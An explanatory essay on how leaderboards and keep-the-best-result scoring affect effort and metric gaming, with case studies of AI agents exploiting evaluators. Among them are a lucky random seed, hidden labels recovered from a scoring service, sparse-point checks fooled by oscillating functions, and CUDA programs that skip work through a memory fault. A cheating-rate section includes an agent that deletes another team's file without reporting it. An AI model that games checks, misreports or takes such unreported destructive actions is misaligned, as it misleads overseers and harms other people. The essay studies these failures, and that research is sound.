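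A search program doesn't have this restraint unless somebody builds it in. If it stores the best result so far separately, a failed attempt wastes only time, and the next attempt can start from the same place. A fund manager who loses half the money, by contrast, has to start the next year with what is left.

### When everyone can see the record

Competitors also respond to how high the record is. Organisers often assume that a public leaderboard makes people try harder. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, tested this at Purdue University with a simple contest:

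1. Two students each start with $10.
2. In each of ten rounds, a student may pay $1 to draw a random score. The average draw is 8, and higher scores are rarer.
3. Each student keeps their best draw.
4. After the last round, the student with the higher score wins $10.

In one version, students saw only their own scores. In the other, a leaderboard also showed the best score so far.

The last round shows how a leaderboard can reduce effort. If the leader has stopped drawing, a $1 draw pays off on average for the other student (the follower) only if the chance of beating the best score is above 10%, so a very high score makes the follower give up. The leader stops at a lower score, because a new draw helps the leader only if the follower would otherwise have overtaken. For that to happen, both students have to beat the current best, and the leader's draw has to be the higher of the two. If q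 is the chance that one draw beats the current best, the draw is worth 10 × q²/2 dollars to the leader, which is more than its $1 cost only if q is above about 45%.

Hudja and colleagues solved the full ten-round game and then ran it with 96 students. They repeated it with 172 other students in groups of four, who competed for $30. The average number of draws per contest was:

| Contest | Predicted, own scores only | Predicted, leaderboard | Observed, own scores only | Observed, leaderboard |
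|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 8.36 | 6.34 | 8.50 | 7.54 |
| Four players | 26.17 | 21.40 | 18.83 | 14.93 |

The leaderboard reduced effort by 11% with two players and by 21% with four. In the two-player contests, the winning score was also significantly higher without the leaderboard. As predicted, leaders drew less often than followers. In the last round, when the best score was 15 or less, 20% of leaders and 63% of followers drew.

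Followers kept drawing more often than the theory predicts. When the best score was above 15 in the last round, 39% of them paid for a draw, against a predicted 21%. In the four-player contests, followers drew more often if they had tended, in a separate task, to keep paying for projects they had already put money into.

The result depends on the length of the contest. In theory, a leaderboard increases effort and produces a better winner if there are enough rounds, because a follower has time to catch up. Hudja and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Lemus and Marshall fitted a model to data from Kaggle's competitions. In their simulations, a leaderboard increased both the number of submissions and the quality of the winner, and student contests supported this.

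The laboratory contest also left out two things that matter in research. Each draw was independent, so nobody could build on the best result or see from it that a higher score was possible. A Kaggle team can hide a good score until the last round, but nobody could do that here because the leaderboard showed the best draw automatically.

### Stopping just past the record

AI researchers who want a publishable result have a similar reason to stop early. Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that this makes benchmark progress look smoother than the underlying advances. The record on ImageNet rose fairly steadily for years, although only about ten kinds of improvement account for most of the gain.

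Greenblatt's main example is batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between a network's layers in a standard range. It was a large advance, and removing it would badly hurt later models that use it. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%, the figure Baidu later announced it had beaten. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their model once they passed the record.

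Unlike Bubka, the researchers needn't have had a better result in reserve. They only had to decide that another month of tuning wasn't worth it. Other teams could then adopt the technique, tune it further and set records of their own. If a new technique eventually adds two points and each team stops after gaining 0.25, one sudden advance appears on the chart as eight small ones.

The argument is plausible, but one example can't establish it. Greenblatt describes the essay as quickly written and gives growing computing power as another reason for the smooth curve. A reader objected that gains have to look small once accuracy is well above 90%. Greenblatt also names an exception, the ResNet design, which apparently beat the record by a wide margin because doing so was easy. Gábor Melis and colleagues found that a well-tuned older language model could beat newer designs, which shows that researchers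 sometimes leave large gains unclaimed but not why.

Greenblatt concludes from this only that smooth benchmark curves are weak evidence of smooth progress where researchers have different incentives. Another reader doubted that the incentives would differ much, because they expected many people to chase tiny improvements on whatever measure matters at the time.

### Why developers keep overtaking one another

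Stopping just past the record works only until a rival does the same. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game between companies whose language models compete on a benchmark. Each model has some general capability, and its developer can raise its score further by training it specifically for the benchmark. A developer's payoff is

reward for rank − cost of the extra training

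Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 79 without extra training. Each unit of training adds one point, first place is worth three units more than second, and A wins ties. No pair of training levels is stable:

1. If neither developer trains, B's can take first place for slightly more than one unit.
2. A's developer can then retake the lead with a little training, and B's can respond, until A reaches 82.
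3. Beating 82 would cost B's developer more than three units, so it is better not to train at all.
4. B is then back at 79, which makes A's two units a waste. A's developer does better without them, and B's can overtake again.

In the model both developers choose at the same time, so these steps describe their reasoning rather than a series of releases. A set of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that none exists if, for any two neighbouring models, overtaking costs less than the higher rank is worth. If overtaking costs at least that much for every pair, then in equilibrium nobody does any extra training and the models rank by capability.

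When scores are close, a small improvement is enough to overtake a competitor, so gaming is worst on benchmarks where the leading models all do very well or all do badly. Prizes for first place alone make it worse among the leaders, while rewards that decline gradually with rank weaken the incentive to overtake.

The proof covers only cases where each developer chooses a specific amount of training. A stable outcome may still exist if developers choose the amount at random, as it does in some auctions where losing bidders also pay.

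### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues analyse *tune-before-test*, a remedy in which the organiser trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. This training has diminishing returns, so once every model has had some, a weaker model needs much more of it to catch up. In the example, if overtaking A took four units instead of one, B's developer would have no reason to try.

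To see how strong the effect might be, the researchers trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on Winogrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for capability and fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without common tuning, one model could overtake the next with 18 extra training steps, but after 3,000 steps of common tuning, it needed at least 384,668 extra steps.

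The increase is so large because the fitted scores depend on the logarithm of the number of steps. If two models differed only in their starting score, the weaker one would have to multiply its training by a fixed factor to catch up. If 18 steps are enough when neither model has taken any, that factor is about 19, so after both have taken 3,000 steps, the weaker model would need about 54,000 more. In the fitted curves, larger models also gain more from each step, which makes catching up even harder.

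Much less tuning might restore a stable outcome. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up one rank were worth 1,000 training steps, about four steps of common tuning would deter overtaking, even for the two models that are hardest to separate.

These numbers are rough. The researchers observed only 3,000 training steps, so the figure of 384,668 comes from extending the curves more than a hundred times beyond the data. All five models came from one family, and models from different companies may respond differently to the same tuning. The theory assumes that scores contain no luck and that developers know how capable their rivals' models are, so it doesn't cover a company that tests 27 versions privately and publishes the luckiest.

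Tune-before-test also changes what the benchmark measures, because a model that learns quickly from the tuning data can narrow the gap with one that was better beforehand. It requires the organiser to train every entry, which is difficult when a company keeps its model's weights private.

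## Cases in which AI agents gamed a record

An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments in the time a person needs for a few, so it finds a metric's weak points sooner. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, some agents kept lucky results or exploited faulty evaluators, and some contest entries used methods that the rules didn't clearly allow.

Scoring against the best result so far didn't necessarily cause the gaming. An agent with a plain score target, meaning an instruction to score as high as possible, has many of the same incentives. None of the five projects ran the same agents under both kinds of scoring, so the cause in each case has to be inferred from how the gaming worked.

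### Autoresearch and the lucky seed

Karpathy's autoresearch measures *validation bits per byte*, the average number of bits a language model needs to encode each byte of text that it didn't see in training. Lower is better. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, a researcher writes a text file with directions to explore, and the agent then repeatedly edits the training program, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, measures the result, and keeps or reverts the edit. It runs twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. Because the training time is fixed, the agent finds settings that suit one chip but may not suit another.

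In one session in March 2026, the metric fell 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The gains from the two-day run of 700 experiments held up on a larger model. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, the agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and its 20 or so changes also improved a model with 24. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. There would be no reason to expect a change that won only by luck on the small model to help the larger one. But the 11% is the combined effect of all the changes, so a few of them could still be useless, especially as luck alone would produce about six records in a run of that length.

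At least one change that the agent kept was plainly luck. A progress chart for the project ended with an improvement labelled "random seed 42 -> 137". The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, which sets the network's starting values, among other things. Changing it runs the same method with different random values. Readers on the forum Hacker News noticed the label, and one remarked how far it was from the project's grand description of autonomous research.

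In a later session, the agent tried seed 137 again, and it didn't help. An apparent gain from gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training also failed to reproduce. Karpathy commented that such results are fragile.

The agent broke no rule, since the seed was in the file it could edit. The evaluator worked correctly, and the network trained with seed 137 may even have been slightly better than its predecessor. But the loop was meant to find better training methods, and changing the seed doesn't improve the method.

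Fortune (2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had partly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of programs that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Those programs don't read research papers or form hypotheses, but they would also have kept a lucky seed if they had been able to change the seed.

An agent with a plain score target would also have a reason to look for a lucky seed, but under the keep-if-better rule, trying one other seed was enough. Every later change then had to beat the lucky score. Running each candidate with three seeds and comparing the averages would have made this less likely, but it would also have cut a night's work from about 100 experiments to 33.

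### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only labels available come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The metric is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

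W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy when trained without correct labels, and C is its accuracy when trained with them. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, more than twice the 336 hours that two people have in seven days.

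The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set, so the record of 0.97 was measured on data that was also used for selection.

The researchers also built a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the model had to judge whether solutions were correct. Across the project, the agents found several ways to score well without solving the intended problem:

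| What agents did | Why it raised the score | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one | It selected for luck on the test data | Luck, leading to overfitting |
| Picked the most common answer to a mathematics problem | The most common answer was often right | Flaw in the dataset |
| Grouped programs by which AI model had probably written them | Some models' programs were correct more often | Flaw in the dataset |
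| Wrote and ran tests on the programs | The tests showed which programs worked, without help from either model | Gap in the rules |

Agents also exploited the scoring service to recover some of the hidden labels, which was an evaluator fault.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to exploit. On the coding task, for example, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not reveal whether a program was correct. When they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks.

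Limiting submissions didn't solve the problem either. It suppressed the tricks only when agents were limited to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks. A limit reduces what an agent can learn from its scores, but a shortcut such as picking the most common answer can work on the first submission.

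A common check for overfitting also failed to detect the shortcuts. Each task had a second test set with a different kind of data, such as problems from a mathematics competition. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding datasets did well on the second sets too, because the same shortcuts worked there.

To test whether the main results were real, Wen and colleagues applied two methods that agents had found on the chat task to mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no other changes. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much weaker on coding. The 0.97 therefore wasn't just luck or a quirk of the chat data, although two methods are a small sample.

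The researchers then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple, and they didn't report a production test of the 0.97 method. Still, they concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents worked with. This is also a form of overfitting, but to a whole research setup instead of a set of test questions.

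The project also compared two teams of nine agents. On one team, each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction, while agents on the other team chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and reached a higher final score.

Wen and colleagues measured variety by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

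Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is 3.17 bits if nine agents work on nine different families and zero if they all work on the same one. The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, mainly *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Assigned directions prevented this.

Some of the difference could be chance, because each condition had only one team. Giving Li's three agents different instructions didn't help, but their task may have offered fewer distinct approaches. More detailed instructions weren't better. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because many sensible-sounding ideas didn't work.

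This case is close to a test of the plain score target, because the agents saw the score of every submission and no rule made them discard one that fell short of the record. They still gamed the metric, so this kind of gaming does not require comparing each result with the best so far. However, choosing the best of many seeds also relies on keeping only the maximum.

### AlphaEvolve and approximate checks

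AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to revise programs and builds mainly on those that score well. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. In most of these, the goal is to find the best object by some measure, such as the smallest set of points with a given property.

The system usually evolved search programs instead of the objects themselves. Each program started from the record, the best object found so far, and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score was the quality of the best object it found. Early in a run, programs that searched broadly tended to do well, and later ones made fine adjustments.

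Georgiev and colleagues report what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup. One source was a check that only approximated the real condition. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 101 evenly spaced points. This function passes:

f(x) = 1 − 3 sin²(100πx)

The function equals 1 at every point the evaluator checks and −2 halfway between those points. If negative values improve the score, a search that tries enough functions will tend to find one like this. In tasks that used cheap language models, the system also exploited their unreliable answers.

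A check like the one in this example has a standard repair. If the function's slope never exceeds L and the checked points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest checked point. Requiring f to be at least Lh/2 at every checked point therefore guarantees that f is never negative. The function above has a maximum slope of about 942, so with h = 0.01 it would have to be at least 4.7 at each point, and it fails.

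Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's design strongly affects the quality of the results. Besides closing loopholes, they had to design evaluators that steered the search away from trivial solutions. On a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting how many touched. The search then worked better and faster, presumably because small improvements often don't change the count.

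For their strongest results, they didn't have to rely on the evaluator. One problem concerns *Kakeya sets* in a finite grid. In three dimensions, the grid has p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and the coordinates wrap round at p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

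p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The first two terms match the best earlier bound, and the improvement is in the small remainder. An AI system called Deep Think proved the formula, and another, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that a computer could check line by line. In four and five dimensions, the system also found sets that refined the known bounds, and the researchers checked those proofs by hand.

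A valid set is valid however the program found it, so luck in the search doesn't matter for a result like this. Overfitting can still occur when a program has to work for every prime but the evaluator tests only some. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on a published construction with tricks that happened to work for small primes. Only a proof can show that a formula holds for the primes that weren't tested.

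Knowing the record sometimes helped the system. On a related problem, it first found only sets much larger than the best known ones. When the researchers told it what size was possible, it immediately found much smaller ones, and it eventually matched the known size apart from lower-order terms. A published record can therefore help in deciding where to keep looking, even without a reward for beating it.

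A plain score target would have rewarded the false solutions just as much, since they came from faulty checks. But starting every program from the best object so far adds a risk. If that object is false, later programs have to start from it and beat a score that may be impossible for any valid object to reach.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites common machine-learning operations as faster programs for graphics chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) scored each program by its speed-up, which is the running time of the standard version in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, divided by that of the new program. A program counted only if its output matched the standard version's.

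The system tested its programs on 250 tasks from a collection called KernelBench. It at least matched PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the announcement's claim of much larger speed-ups, "as high as 10—100x".

A Twitter user called main_horse tested some of the published programs and helped to uncover a memory fault in the evaluator that let some programs avoid the correctness check. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes one fault of this type. The program does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds a correct answer. Doing nothing takes almost no time, so the measured speed-up can be enormous.

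*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana admitted the fault within days. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports that Ha told Nikkei Asia the system had "cheated" and that the real gains looked closer to 10% to 100%. Those gains equal a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 on the metric.

The company's researchers published a fuller correction in September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they left out tasks that programs could exploit. Some false speed-ups were between 50x and 120x. One false result of 100x among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.5x but barely changes the median.

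Many of the exploitable tasks were badly designed. In some, the output hardly changed between inputs, so a program could skip most of the calculation and still pass. In others, the standard version was needlessly slow. The September paper introduced a new benchmark that tests each program with several input sizes and starting values and measures time in more than one way. On this benchmark, the system reached speed-ups of up to 2.5 times for the calculations a network makes to produce an output, and smaller speed-ups for those it needs only during training.

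The CUDA Engineer also shows how picking the best result can make a rare exploit common among the winners. Its February archive held 17,481 programs that had passed the correctness check, about 70 per task. If one in a hundred of these, spread randomly across the tasks, had exploited a fault, about half of the tasks would have at least one such program, and that program would often be the fastest.

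*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how researchers screened out gamed programs when they compared their own system with Sakana's. For 59 of the tasks, they reviewed the fastest program in Sakana's archive, rejected it if it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, and moved on to the next fastest. They could do this because Sakana had kept the slower programs, which a loop that stores only the best result so far would have discarded.

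The cause was an evaluator fault, so a plain score target would have rewarded the same programs. Such faults are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at the command line. Current models could exploit 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description.

### Parameter Golf

In March 2026 OpenAI opened Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best small language model. The trained model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The metric was again bits per byte on a fixed sample of web text. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

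To guard against lucky results, the organisers required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). Entrants also had to submit enough training runs to show an improvement of that size at the 1% significance level. Three runs were typical, according to CodeSOTA, a guide to the contest. The organisers waived the requirement for entries that only made the same training run faster.

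This test is demanding. Suppose the record is a loss of 1.900 nats and a new entry has to get below 1.895. Three runs score 1.892, 1.893 and 1.894. Their average beats the record by 0.007, but an ordinary t-test against the 1.895 limit gives a p-value of about 4%, so the entry fails. If all three runs were 0.003 lower, the p-value would be about 0.7% and the entry would pass. Autoresearch's new seed would very likely have failed this test.

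But the test accounts only for luck between training runs. It relies on entrants to report their runs honestly, and the rules forbade trying thousands of seeds and showing only the best. It also can't detect overfitting to the web text, because all the runs used the same sample.

The contest produced real progress. The organisers' baseline scored 1.22 bits per byte. Six weeks later the best models scored about 1.06, according to *Parameter Golf*, an essay by a participant. That is about 13% lower.

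Many entries were small changes to the existing leaders. OpenAI saw this as partly useful, because good ideas spread quickly and other people refined them. One entry it praised had combined two or three earlier improvements and then got a deeper model to work. But the many similar entries created noise. On some days hundreds arrived, too many for the organisers to inspect by hand, so they built an AI tool to flag doubtful ones for human review.

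Some entries were clearly wrong. On 27 March, OpenAI's public list included entries with claimed scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035 bits per byte, while ordinary entries were between 1.1 and 1.2. At 0.00000035 bits per byte, a gigabyte of text would take up 44 bytes, which no model can come near unless it already has the text. The Hutter Prize entry *fx2-cmix* needed about 111 million bytes for a gigabyte of Wikipedia.

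Other cases involved a subtle rule about *test-time training*, in which a model keeps learning during the test. According to CodeSOTA, a model could learn from a piece of the test text only after the evaluator had scored its predictions for that piece. For example, a model could predict the first page, learn from it and then predict the second, but learning from the second page before predicting it would reveal the answers. One successful entry followed this order and reset the model at the start of each document. *Parameter Golf*, another participant's website, lists 456 entries and notes that the organisers often closed entries because of illegal test-time training.

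OpenAI reports that when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. An agent that looks for ideas on the leaderboard has good reason to start from the best-scoring entry, but the score doesn't show whether that entry is valid.

Experiments from November 2026 suggest that a rejection wouldn't have stopped this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six current models. The agents could see a shared list of their teammates' submissions:

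| What the agent had seen | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty list, with the information that work passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier task, then an empty list on a new one | 70% |

When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied the cheat even if it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The results imply that organisers should hide invalid entries as well as disqualify them.

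Cheating spread in Vaid's experiments even though an agent's work had to pass a test rather than beat a record. So a public list of successful entries may be enough to explain the copying in Parameter Golf, without record scoring. Record scoring probably encouraged the many small variations, because the easiest way to beat a record by a fixed margin is to start from the entry that holds it.

Parameter Golf also had a separate track for entries that didn't aim at the record, which gives a rough comparison. The organisers cared less about these entries' scores than about whether the approach was technically interesting. They highlighted 15 entries, including models that don't generate text one word after another, and their three favourites weren't necessarily the three best scorers. Half of the entries on that track's leaderboard still beat the 1.22 baseline, and the best reached 1.12. OpenAI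 thinks coding agents helped here too, because they made speculative ideas easier to try.

So the same kinds of agents produced more unusual work when they were rewarded for how interesting it was. But participants chose their own track, and people with unusual ideas had good reason to choose this one. The comparison therefore can't show how much the scoring changed what any one participant did.

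### How often current agents cheat

The five cases don't show how common cheating is, because people write about the striking ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives a more systematic estimate. It averages how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times.

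The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
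| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition of cheating includes tampering with the evaluator, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example from Faisal, which involved no record to beat, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

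Estimates from UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, have a similar limit. It uses an automated monitor to count cheating in tests where nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which the rate of cheating was 70% even though the instructions asked for a solution without shortcuts.

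Even the lowest rate in the table could matter in a long search. At 0.8% per run, an agent would cheat about once in a night of 100 autoresearch experiments, and a single false score can set the record if it is high enough. The rate in such a loop could be quite different, since Gray Swan's scenarios don't involve repeated attempts to beat a best score. To isolate the effect of record scoring, researchers would need to give the same agents the same tasks under two reward schemes, one that rewards the score itself and one that rewards only a new record.
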